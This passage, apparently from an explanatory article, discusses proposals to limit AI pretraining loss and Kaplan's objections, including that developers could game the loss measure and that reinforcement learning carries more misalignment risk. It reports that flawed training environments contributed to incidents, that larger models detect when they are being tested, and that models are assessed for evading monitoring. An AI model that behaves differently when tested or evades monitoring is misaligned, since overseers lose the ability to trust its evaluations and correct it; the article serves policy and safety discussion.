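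凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, explains Kaplan's other two objections. The first is that a developer could avoid the limit by changing its training in ways that worsen the measured loss but barely weaken the model. The second is that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

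The last objection matters most for restricted systems. Pretraining is the part of training closest to imitation, so a limit on loss would restrict how well a model may predict text while leaving developers free to train it for reward. Cohen and Hutter recommend nearly the opposite. Kaplan's figures also suggest that better pretraining may not make models less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. IT之家 also reports Kaplan's warning that these models are better at detecting when someone is testing them, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

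Kaplan would combine pretraining loss with tests of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He also recommends placing outside auditors inside companies and waiting before using a new model to develop its successor. Measures like these would narrow the gap between restricted systems and their rivals if every developer had to stop at the same level of ability. But developers could comply without building a restricted system, since a model could stay below every limit and still work in ways no person would. The limits could also stop a restricted system, because a large enough team of human-like copies might speed up AI research more than the rules allowed.
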